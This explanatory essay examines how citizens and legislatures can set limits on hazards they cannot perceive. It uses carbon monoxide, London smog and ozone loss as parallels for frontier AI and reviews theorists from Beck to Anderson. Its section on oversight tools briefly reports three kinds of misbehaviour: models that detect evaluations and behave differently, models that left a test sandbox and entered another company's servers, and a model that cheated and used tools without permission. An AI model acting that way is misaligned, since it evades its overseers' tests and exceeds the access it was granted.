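# Public oversight of AI risks that citizens cannot directly perceive

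## Hazards people can sense and hazards they cannot

Public oversight of AI risks means voters, elected bodies and citizens' panels (groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and make recommendations) setting limits on dangerous artificial intelligence systems. Many of the dangers are hidden hazards, which the people exposed to them cannot detect with their own senses. Smoke in a room is a perceptible hazard, while carbon monoxide is a hidden one.

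People notice smoke at once because it stings their eyes, and they open a window, take the pan off the heat or leave without needing an instrument or an expert. Incomplete burning of wood, coal or gas also produces carbon monoxide, which has no colour, smell or taste. Moberg, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Global, regional, and national mortality due to unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning, 2000–2021*, estimated that accidental carbon monoxide poisoning killed 28,900 people worldwide in 2021, and judged such poisoning almost entirely preventable. The symptoms are little help in detecting it. Those listed in the US CDC's *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics* include headache, dizziness and an upset stomach, which resemble flu, so someone with a faulty boiler may well go to bed instead of leaving the house.

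Whether a hazard is perceptible depends partly on the person. Smells wake sleepers less readily than sights or sounds do, according to *Dream engineering*, a paper on stimulating the senses during sleep, so smoke at night is close to a hidden hazard. Lawmakers can also make a hidden hazard perceptible. In 1937 odourless natural gas built up in a school in New London, Texas, and exploded when an employee switched on an electric sander. Texas then required a foul-smelling additive in all gas for commercial and industrial use, and the practice has since become standard across the industry, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA. The gas is just as explosive, but anyone who can smell it can now report a leak.

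### Three ways a hazard can be hidden

The clearest example of an AI hazard that people cannot sense is a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. Developers train modern models on huge amounts of data instead of programming each ability, and models sometimes gain abilities that their developers did not predict. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. Someone asking a chatbot for a cooking recipe cannot tell whether it could also help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that ability.

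In early December 2026, Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and other companies, along with the US government, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. The newsletter writer thezvi concluded from this in *AI #197* that AI will gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

A delayed hazard causes harm so slowly, or so long after exposure, that people do not connect the harm with its cause. One clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Patients would not have noticed this decline, which appears only when someone compares detection rates over time. This is one study over a few months, and nobody yet knows whether such a decline would continue, level off or reverse over years.

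*Collective Societal Risks*, Heidi Lund's analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes a wider class of slow effects. Systems that recommend, rank and nudge can lawfully shift behaviour and markets by reaching many people repeatedly. European Union (EU) regulators mostly act when there is an identifiable incident, an injured individual and a clear cause, and an effect that accumulates across a whole population may have none of these. Lund's argument is about how the law is structured, and does not establish how large the effects are.

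People without training may not recognise a technical hazard even when it is in plain view. Companies publish test scores for their models, but a model with a good score can still have a serious fault. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. To a patient, the unsafe advice would have seemed kind and fluent. Finding the problem took specialists who knew which further test to run, and even specialists lack the means to find some faults. A large model's workings are spread across billions or trillions of numerical settings, and researchers often cannot trace why a particular input led to a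 particular output.

AI also makes some familiar things harder to judge by eye and ear. In its five-yearly study, Stanford University's AI100 panel concluded that photographs and recordings are no longer reliable proof (Infobae, *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Someone who answers a call from a cloned voice can hear the voice but cannot hear that it is fake.

The categories overlap, and carbon monoxide falls into all three. It is invisible, low concentrations do harm over long periods, and doctors can miss the diagnosis because the symptoms resemble those of common illnesses. In all three categories, the people at risk have little reason to complain, so there is less pressure on whoever is causing the harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their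 source".

### Four steps of control

To control any hazard, a society has to do four things:

1. notice that the hazard exists;
2. measure how large it is;
3. decide how much of it is acceptable;
4. check that people keep to the limit.

A person in a smoky kitchen can detect the smoke, judge whether it is acceptable and respond largely unaided. When a hazard is hidden, somebody has to organise each of these steps. From 2010 Hackney Homes, which managed council housing in one London borough, fitted carbon monoxide alarms in 22,831 homes, and McCann, Close and colleagues (2013) studied the results in *Indoor Carbon Monoxide*. A sensor in each alarm measured the gas. A British standard set the limits of what was acceptable, such as 50 parts per million for 60 to 90 minutes, and the alarm alerted the tenant when the gas exceeded them. An engineer then tested every gas appliance in the home and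 disconnected any defective one.

Over six months, tenants reported 106 alarms. Engineers investigated 104 of them and found at least one defective boiler, cooker or fire in 36. Somebody in the home felt ill in only 6.7% of cases, a rate that McCann and colleagues attributed to ordinary seasonal illness, so symptoms alone would probably have revealed few of these faults.

The instruments need checking as well. In 28 of the 104 cases the engineer recorded a problem with the alarm, such as a low battery, and in 12 the alarm was in an unsuitable place. American figures are worse. The fire-safety association NFPA's *Carbon monoxide* page lists 82,245 incidents in 2023 that needed a fire department's response, 79,051 alarm malfunctions and 79,286 activations where crews found no gas, so roughly a third of the total were real incidents.

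Noticing, measuring and checking a hazard rest mainly on fact, while deciding how much of it is acceptable depends on values. A better instrument can settle an argument about whether a boiler leaks. The World Health Organization's guideline for carbon monoxide allows an average of 26 parts per million over one hour and 9 over eight hours. The Hackney alarms stayed silent below 50, however long the exposure lasted, so they would not have sounded in a home with a steady 30 parts per million, even though it breached the guideline all day. The guideline covers long, low exposure as well as sudden poisoning, while the alarm is mainly for sudden poisoning. Toxicologists can work out what each concentration does to the blood, but their measurements cannot determine how much slow harm is worth accepting in return for fewer alarms and call-outs.

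A society can set a risk threshold, a limit on how much risk is acceptable, such as one death per million people per year. Engineers can estimate whether a factory meets that threshold, but their training gives them no special authority over whether the neighbours ought to accept that risk.

The division between factual steps and value judgements is not entirely clean. Choosing which harms to measure, and how many false alarms to accept for each real one, requires value judgements within the factual steps. Facts also constrain the choice of limit, since a limit is of little use if nobody can measure whether it has been exceeded. Still, the division explains why hidden hazards put the public in an awkward position. Citizens' strongest claim is to decide what is acceptable, but they depend on specialists to notice, measure and check the hazards. This dependence is central to the sociologist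 Ulrich Beck's idea of the "risk society".

### Frontier models and the tools for overseeing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model from two years ago is now an ordinary one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Few organisations can afford that. Most are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Chinese developers.

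AI developers do much of the testing of their own models. Outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine some models, often with less access than the developer's staff have.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of scored questions or a "red-teaming" exercise, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw harmful output from the model. Evaluations are the main way of measuring AI hazards, but they are much less dependable than a gas sensor. Results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Some models also now show evaluation awareness, meaning they detect that they are probably being tested and may behave differently as a result.

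A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, such as tightening security and monitoring use more closely if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025. In practice, companies make much of the decision about acceptable risk in these frameworks, and they set different limits. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

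An independent audit is a check of a developer's safety claims by a body the developer does not control, unlike the audits companies conduct on themselves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82*. This would have gone further than self-auditing, but a competitor is less independent than an inspector from outside the industry.

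An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Incident reports can reveal problems that the tests missed, as when OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered another company's servers. They come after the event, and there are still too few of them to judge how well developers' precautions work. A few governments have begun to write some of these practices into law.

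### The position at the end of 2026

OpenAI alone has more than one billion active users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, according to CTV News' *openai says has more than 1 billion active users*. Those people see finished products, but the leading companies also have stronger systems that they run only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal systems appeal to companies because they can work with sensitive data, speed up the company's own research, and take on tasks too valuable or too risky to open to outsiders.

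*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 20 AI researchers. Half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". The sample is small, and some interviewees thought commercial pressure and leaks would push against keeping these models internal.

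In September 2026, OpenAI called off the debut of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its annual conference, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in TVN24's *Już nie moda, a trend. Ponad miliard tygodniowo*. The model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat, and sometimes used outside tools without asking the user, even where that was risky. OpenAI both found the fault and decided that it was too serious for release. If it had released the model, people outside the company would have had little information about the fault. According to Infobae, the AI100 panel concluded that billions of people already feel the effects of AI and have had almost no say in how it developed.

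Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the public could have more of a say, and none settles it alone. Arguments about expertise and democracy can clarify who ought to decide, but not whether those people would decide well. Historical cases offer some evidence on that, since legislatures have acted on smoke, ozone loss and gene splicing, though under conditions that may not recur with AI. Studies of published pollution readings isolate the effect of measurement better than most evidence does, especially where a rule change creates a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that they can treat as if it were a randomised trial. Those results are hard to apply to AI because a pollutant has an agreed unit and most AI dangers do not.

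Election results show how people voted but seldom why. Surveys provide better evidence of people's reasons, but respondents give up nothing by supporting a strict rule. Experiments in which citizens hear evidence and deliberate show what people can conclude with time and help, which few voters get. Tests and incidents show how AI systems behave, but people still have to decide how much of that behaviour to accept. Laws in force show which duties governments have managed to write down, but most AI laws are too recent to have much of a track record.

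## Arguments over whether non-experts can set limits on technical dangers

Long before frontier AI models existed, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers argued about who should set limits on technical dangers, mainly those of chemicals, nuclear power and war. This section compares their arguments by applying each to the same hypothetical case, in which a parliament wants to put a risk threshold for AI into law. The threshold is the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that the parliament will accept from all AI systems combined, where a catastrophe is an event that kills ten million people. One member proposes a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and another proposes 1 in a million.

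Specialists often compare such limits by expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The looser limit allows 1,000 expected deaths a year and the stricter one allows ten. Both are far below Moberg and colleagues' estimate of yearly deaths from accidental carbon monoxide poisoning. Over a century, though, the looser limit leaves about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the stricter one about 0.01%. People accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether it covers everything that matters and who should choose the limit.

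### Dangers that only instruments can detect

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) argued that people exposed to modern dangers depend on specialists to recognize them. People could perceive older dangers directly. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown. Radiation and pesticide residues escape the senses, so the people exposed to them need what Beck called the "sensory organs" of science (theories, experiments and measuring instruments) to learn that a danger exists. Scientists, lawyers and the mass media define the danger for everyone else, which gives them political power.

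Beck still argued against leaving the decision to scientists, because a measurement becomes a statement about risk only when somebody adds a cause and a view of what people should have to put up with. His example was a 1985 report in which West Germany's council of environmental experts found that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if one of two men eats two apples and the other eats none, they have eaten one each on average. The council's next sentence mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children living near industrial sites. By reporting an average, the council had made a choice about whose exposure counted, a choice that chemical measurements could not settle. Beck concluded, "There is no expert on risk." He also insisted that public criticism needs scientific arguments, because without them the critics cannot even perceive what they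 are criticising.

Members of the imagined parliament are in the position Beck described. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 would feel the same as one of 1 in a million to anyone living under it, since nothing would happen in nearly every year. Members need specialists to estimate the probability, but they also need to ask what the specialists left out. Beck complained that studies of reactor safety counted only accidents that engineers could quantify, and ignored matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons and how long a decision binds later generations. An estimate for AI could have the same gap if it covered only failures that people already knew how to model.

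Beck went further and held that any accident probability is too large when one accident means annihilation. Taken literally, this rules out both proposed limits and every other limit above zero. No parliament can reduce the risk to zero, because developers abroad would continue and because doing without AI has its own dangers, such as a pandemic that better tools might have stopped. Beck's argument is stronger as an objection to judging risks only by expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills 8,000 scattered people every year. Each person's yearly risk is also the same in the two cases. But only the first hazard can end human history, and a voter can reasonably care about that difference.

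In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, the American psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The professionals ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year. Lay people's rankings followed deaths much less closely, even though their own estimates of yearly deaths roughly matched the statistics.

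Other qualities of the hazards explained the gap. When people rated hazards on a list of characteristics, two factors accounted for most of the variation. Slovic called one "dread risk", which covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The other, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, unfamiliar, impossible to observe and slow to show their effects. Unknown risk comes close to describing a hidden hazard, and an AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both factors.

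Slovic thought there was some wisdom in the public's greater worry about unfamiliar risks. A train crash reveals little about future crashes because people already understand railways, but a small accident in a poorly understood system may be a sign of much worse to come. An engineer who puts a dam's yearly failure probability at 1 in a million can draw on a long record of dams, but a specialist who gives that figure for a frontier model has no such record, so voters have some reason to trust the second figure less. However, people who talk to a chatbot every day may stop worrying about it as it becomes familiar, whether or not the models have become any safer.

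These surveys were small and American, and they describe how people judge risks but don't establish that people judge them well. Slovic's later article, *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, put less weight on perception and more on trust. He argued that public conflict over risk is a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust, and not a result of ignorance or irrationality. On that account, a more precise probability would do little to help the parliament if voters distrusted whoever had produced it.

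### The case against relying on public opinion

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the real world is too large and complicated for anyone to know directly, so people respond to pictures of it in their heads, which come largely from newspapers and stereotypes. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that democratic theory assumes a citizen who can form a sound opinion on every public question, and that no such citizen exists or could exist, however good the schools. Even experts are outsiders on nearly everything beyond their own field. He concluded that the public should leave the substance of policy to insiders, but can step in during a crisis to support or oppose the people in charge, judging them by rough signs such as whether they keep to an agreed rule and will submit to an open inquiry.

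Lippmann would let insiders choose between the two limits and leave voters to ask whether AI companies obey the chosen one. But his signs work poorly for a hidden hazard. A company that exceeded a limit of 1 in a million would look the same to outsiders as one that kept to it, so they could use only the second sign, by asking whether the company let inspectors in.

A different objection concerns how public fears grow. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this habit can spread a fear through a whole society. Someone voices a fear, and others who know little about the subject adopt it because people around them seem to believe it. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous. As people repeat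 the fear, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems even more likely. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, called this an availability cascade, and called activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

Kuran and Sunstein's main case was Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The city later built a school there, among more than 200 houses. After the canal overflowed in 1976, tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, though the US Environmental Protection Agency did not consider them threatening. A local resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours, and the national press covered the story. In 1978 New York State agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980, after somebody leaked a study of chromosome damage that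 reviewers later discredited, President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. On the evidence available in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein judged it unproven that Love Canal had ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Smoking, meanwhile, was killing about 400,000 Americans a year and received far less government attention.

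Their other main example from consumer safety was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. By then shops had taken apples off the shelves, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

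The argument from these cases is that most people base their beliefs about risks on what others say, which can be far from what the evidence shows. A government that simply follows public demand would then spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones, and more people would die as a result. Kuran and Sunstein cited an estimate that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money by setting priorities better. They wanted to better insulate civil servants from sudden mass demands through peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a congressional committee to compare risks, and a public database of scientific findings.

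Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't show how often cascades lead to bad rules rather than good ones. Both acknowledged that others defended the science behind the Alar scare, and they credited some campaigns with drawing attention to neglected problems.

The theory counts against both sides of the argument over the AI threshold. A vivid incident could panic the parliament into a rule aimed at the wrong danger, such as a strict limit on the kind of chatbot that had just been in the news. But the availability heuristic also makes dangers without precedent seem unlikely, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that the same facts can lead to very different outcomes depending on the first reports. If those are reassuring, they wrote, "anyone who sounds alarm bells will look foolish". They expected officials to act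 on serious problems that the public overlooks. For a hidden hazard on this scale, public neglect may be a bigger worry than panic.

The theory also does not show that experts should choose the number. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that judging how much a risk matters, once the facts are clear, "requires evaluative judgments that are better made democratically than by experts". They objected to the public's beliefs about how big a danger is. They would let the parliament decide that 1 in 10,000 was too much if it had a sound estimate of the probability and its members had thought about the question and understood the evidence.

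### The case for public judgement

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought the remedy made matters worse. Dewey defined a public as everyone whom other people's dealings affect so seriously that somebody has to look after the consequences. Those people hold information that officials lack. The person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, he wrote, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. He argued that rulers who lose touch with the public end up with private interests and with knowledge of little use for governing. In his view, citizens could leave investigations to others as long as they could judge how the findings bore on their common concerns, an ability that better conditions for debate would develop.

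Dewey's shoe comparison suits smoke and sewage much better than AI. People cannot feel a catastrophe that has not happened, and after one that kills ten million people it would be too late to adjust the limit. So his strongest argument for public knowledge mostly fails for the imagined threshold. His other claim does not depend on anybody feeling harm. Suppose specialists report that a risk limit of 1 in a million would delay some medical advances by several years. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how patients, parents and people with long lives ahead of them weigh it against the lower risk, which they can do without training in machine learning.

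The political scientist Robert Dahl examined a closer parallel, nuclear strategy, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He observed that a small group of officials and specialists already made the gravest decisions about it, largely outside democratic control. The best defence of this arrangement was an old idea he called guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. It holds that good government needs both moral understanding and technical knowledge, and that the few people who have enough of both should rule.

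Dahl replied that technical knowledge does not bring moral understanding. A weapons scientist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill. But deciding whether to accept a slightly higher chance of war to reduce the chance of domination by another state means weighing lives against liberty under great uncertainty, and no science ranks those outcomes. Long specialisation may even narrow a person's judgement. A researcher who can estimate the chance that a model helps somebody make a pathogen is therefore no better placed than a bus driver to say that 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable yearly chance of ten million deaths. Dahl also argued that it would be hard to pick the guardians and stop them from serving themselves.

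Defenders of rule by experts might argue that ordinary citizens, like technical specialists, are not moral experts. Robert Dahl put the burden of proof on these defenders, arguing that each adult's interests and judgement should count equally unless someone can show that a particular group judges the common good better than the public as a whole. He conceded that citizens knew too little to use this authority well. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he suggested choosing about a thousand people by lot to study a single issue, perhaps for a year, and announce their conclusions. This was an early proposal for what is now called a citizens' panel.

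Law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and other co-authors disputed the idea that experts are neutral. Sunstein had extended his argument in a 2005 book, *Laws of Fear*, which recommended giving experts shielded from politics more power over risk. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that he had overlooked "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their view of how society should be run. They contrasted Sunstein's "irrational weigher", who tries to add up costs and benefits and gets them wrong, with a "cultural evaluator", who responds to what a dangerous activity means. On this account, someone who fears handguns may be reacting partly to what guns stand for. If so, experts who dismiss the fear as an error also dismiss a view about how society should be. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, added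 that such worldviews influence expert assessments as well as popular ones.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly another way of getting facts wrong, and that ignoring people's factual errors is hardly undemocratic. This is his central disagreement with Kahan, and part of it is testable. If polarised beliefs came from lazy thinking, careful thinkers should agree with one another more. But according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan's own account of the dispute, several studies found that people who scored highest on measures of deliberate, effortful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns.

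That result weakens Sunstein's explanation, but it also gives little reason to expect informed voters to converge. Clever people may use their skill to defend what their group already believes. In the parliament, a member who admires technology companies and one who distrusts them might disagree about how likely a catastrophe is as well as how much risk to accept, and more reading could push them further apart. Kahan and colleagues saw this danger, and wrote that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that cost-benefit analysis by experts spares the law from a divisive fight over whose values it endorses. In a later article, *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan claimed only that the law should give weight to emotional reactions to risk "at least sometimes", and argued that education and discussion can change these reactions.

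### Citizens choose the limit and specialists choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a middle position in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later essays. He argues that citizens should choose their society's aims, including how to trade one against another when they conflict, while legislators, civil servants and specialists should work out how to achieve them. Citizens have good reason to keep the choice of aims because their interests and equal standing are at stake in it, and they can make it without mastering economics or engineering. If they didn't delegate the means, everyone would need to become a specialist in everything.

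One worry is that specialists may slip their own aims into technical advice. Christiano relied on several checks against this. Specialists within a field criticise each other, and politicians who promote theories that no serious specialist accepts suffer for it. Some people, such as journalists, officials and policy analysts, also understand enough of a field to follow its arguments and enough of politics to explain them to others.

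Under this arrangement, the parliament, or a citizens' panel advising it, sets the threshold at 1 in 10,000, and specialists design the evaluations and safeguards to meet it. This is difficult when the specialists disagree about the probability itself. Suppose five of them estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from existing AI systems at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. The average is about 1 in 450, more than twenty times the limit. An official could therefore find the same systems lawful by using the median or unlawful by using the average.

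Statisticians can explain that the median ignores how alarmed the most worried specialist is, while the average depends almost entirely on that one person. But choosing between them means deciding how much danger to accept if a lone pessimist is right and how much to give up if that person is wrong. Kuran and Sunstein similarly recognised that "conservative assumptions", the cautious guesses regulators use to fill gaps in the evidence, are partly a matter of values.

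So citizens would have to set more than a numerical limit. They would also need to decide what happens when estimates are far apart, for example that a company may not release a model unless even the highest estimate from a qualified expert is below 1 in 1,000. And they would need to decide who has the burden of proof, since requiring a company to show that its model is safe will produce different results from requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous. Specialists can explain the consequences of each rule in plain language. With that help, Christiano's division of labour still seems workable for AI, though citizens would have to revisit the limit as the evidence changed.

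### How a novice can choose between rival experts

Every position so far leaves citizens depending on specialists for the facts, and specialists disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, how a novice could reasonably side with one expert over another without being able to judge the subject. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
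2. whether other experts agree;
3. what qualified judges think of each expert, including the credentials they have awarded;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

Goldman thought track records were especially useful because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. A novice who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. He was more cautious about relying on the number of experts who agree. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If three independent experts are each three times as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it is not, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is safe by 27. Thirty followers who believe whatever a guru believes add no evidence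 beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would agree even if the guru were wrong.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, gave lay people a more practical test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), using climate change as her example. She proposed that they first ask how expert the speaker is, on a scale from lay people to leading researchers in the exact field. They should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, past deception and quotations taken out of context. They should also check whether the speaker behaves responsibly towards critics, and be wary of anyone who avoids peer review or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Finally, they should ask whether trustworthy experts agree. Anderson argued that anyone with a secondary education and internet access could apply this test.

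These tests work well for climate science, because thousands of researchers at universities and public institutes study the climate without working for an oil company. They work less well when the industry being assessed employs most of the experts. Agreement among experts is one of the first cues to fail. An employee who would call a product safe to keep a job is like Goldman's follower, and even honest colleagues may share the same data, methods and blind spots. The company may also have hired people who were already optimistic. Credentials fail for a similar reason if the people qualified to judge an expert's competence come from the same few firms.

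Nearly everyone has a conflict of interest, so conflicts no longer help a novice choose whom to believe. The arguments are hard to compare if the best evidence is in confidential test results that critics cannot see. Beck had already noticed industry building a "counter-science" to contest claims about the harm it caused, which can leave an outsider facing two sets of impressive-looking papers.

Track records hardly help in judging experts' estimates of catastrophic risk, whoever employs the experts. If the yearly probability were 1 in 10,000, the looser limit in the parliament, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9%. If it were 1 in 1,000, the chance would still be 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely favour the optimistic expert over the worried one, and by the time the record became informative, it might be too late to use it.

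A novice can still judge experts by smaller predictions that events will soon confirm or refute, such as whether the next model will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Anderson's test of responsible behaviour also works reasonably well, because outsiders can see whether a company answers its critics, publishes unfavourable results and lets an independent audit go ahead. Testimony against interest deserves extra weight, as when an employee gives up valuable shares to warn about an employer's product. Even then a novice should be careful, because a company can gain from warnings that make its product sound powerful, or from rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Beck observed that parties to a dispute play up some risks to play down others.

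These failures suggest that, before choosing a numerical limit, a parliament could pay for experts who do not depend on the industry, protect employees who speak out, and require companies to publish predictions that others can check. These measures would not turn voters into specialists, but they would give voters evidence to which they could apply Goldman's and Anderson's cues.

### Whether people would behave as the arguments assume

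Several of these disputes depend on predictions about behaviour. Lippmann expected that citizens would never give public questions enough attention, while Dewey expected that they would if the conditions of debate improved. Kuran and Sunstein said that how far cascades distort public judgement in any particular case is an empirical matter. Anderson had argued that judging climate experts was easy, and then had to explain why so many Americans got it wrong. She pointed to misleading media coverage and to people's habit of talking mostly with others who agree with them.

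The philosophers mostly set aside the lobbying, party discipline and upcoming elections that complicate decisions by legislatures and governors. In early 1980 New York's governor, Hugh Carey, appointed a panel of experts to review the evidence on Love Canal, and it endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the panel's findings had no appreciable influence on what followed. Carey later secured $15 million in federal help towards buying the residents' homes, at a time when President Carter needed his support to win the Democratic nomination.

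Love Canal alone cannot show how often this happens, and it was an unusual hidden hazard because it had named streets, frightened parents and a leader who kept it on television. Gene splicing in the 1970s had none of these, yet Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board of ordinary citizens to review it. Even a sound argument that voters are entitled to choose between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million does not show whether they would take the trouble, or whether their representatives would hold to the choice once a large employer objected.

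## How past laws dealt with smoke, ozone loss and gene splicing

Legislators have often set limits on dangers whose science few of them understood. Coal smoke over London, the thinning of the ozone layer and gene splicing in university laboratories are three of the best-documented cases. The public's role in the four steps of control varied greatly among them.

### Coal smoke in London

On 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke from London's coal fires and power stations near the ground. The smog lasted until 9 December, left black ooze on the pavements and was thick enough to stop the buses, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Anyone could see it, but Londoners were used to yellow fogs, which they called "pea-soupers". Florists ran out of flowers for funerals, yet according to National Geographic the government took the smog for another pea-souper and health authorities played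 down its effects.

Everyone could see the London fog of 1952, but it took statistics to count the deaths it caused. The first count was about 4,000. Deaths stayed unusually high through January and February 1953, and the Ministry of Health blamed influenza. In *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, Bell and Davis (2001) re-examined insurance claims, hospital admissions, influenza reports and pollution readings. They rejected the influenza explanation and put the toll at about 12,000 by the end of February. By their estimate, the first count missed about two-thirds of the deaths, probably because a pneumonia death in February looked like any other winter death.

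Parliament took three and a half years to act on the London smog of December 1952. Harold Macmillan, then the housing minister, told colleagues in a 1953 memorandum that "we cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". A committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver recommended national legislation in 1954. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, then introduced his own bill but withdrew it when the government promised one. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956.

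The main limit in Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 was a ban on "dark smoke" from chimneys, with some exceptions. Inspectors judged the smoke by eye, comparing the plume with the Ringelmann chart, a card printed with grids of black lines that run from pale to solid. Smoke was dark if it matched shade 2 or darker. Anyone in the street could also see a chimney breaking the rules. Councils could declare smoke control areas, where households had to burn smokeless fuel, and public money covered seven-tenths of the cost of converting a fireplace.

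Smoke over London fell steeply in the decade after the Clean Air Act of 1956. Burning coal also gave off sulphur dioxide, which is colourless, and the Act set no limit on it. When another smog settled in December 1962, there was much less smoke than in 1952, but sulphur dioxide came close to its 1952 level and several hundred people died. The smaller death toll suggests that cutting smoke had saved lives, but air that looked cleaner could still kill. Taller power station chimneys then spread the sulphur over a wider area, and some of it fell on Scandinavia as acid rain.

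Ordinary polluted air killed thousands more people every year than the great smogs did, according to Dialogue Earth, and hardly anyone noticed at the time. Finding that harm took comparisons of death rates over long periods and, later, monitors that could detect particles too fine to see.

### A thinning layer that nobody could feel

The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they were odourless, non-toxic and non-flammable, so users had no sign of the harm. CFCs were also so stable that they drifted unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where strong ultraviolet light broke them apart and released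 chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, and some CFCs last for a century.

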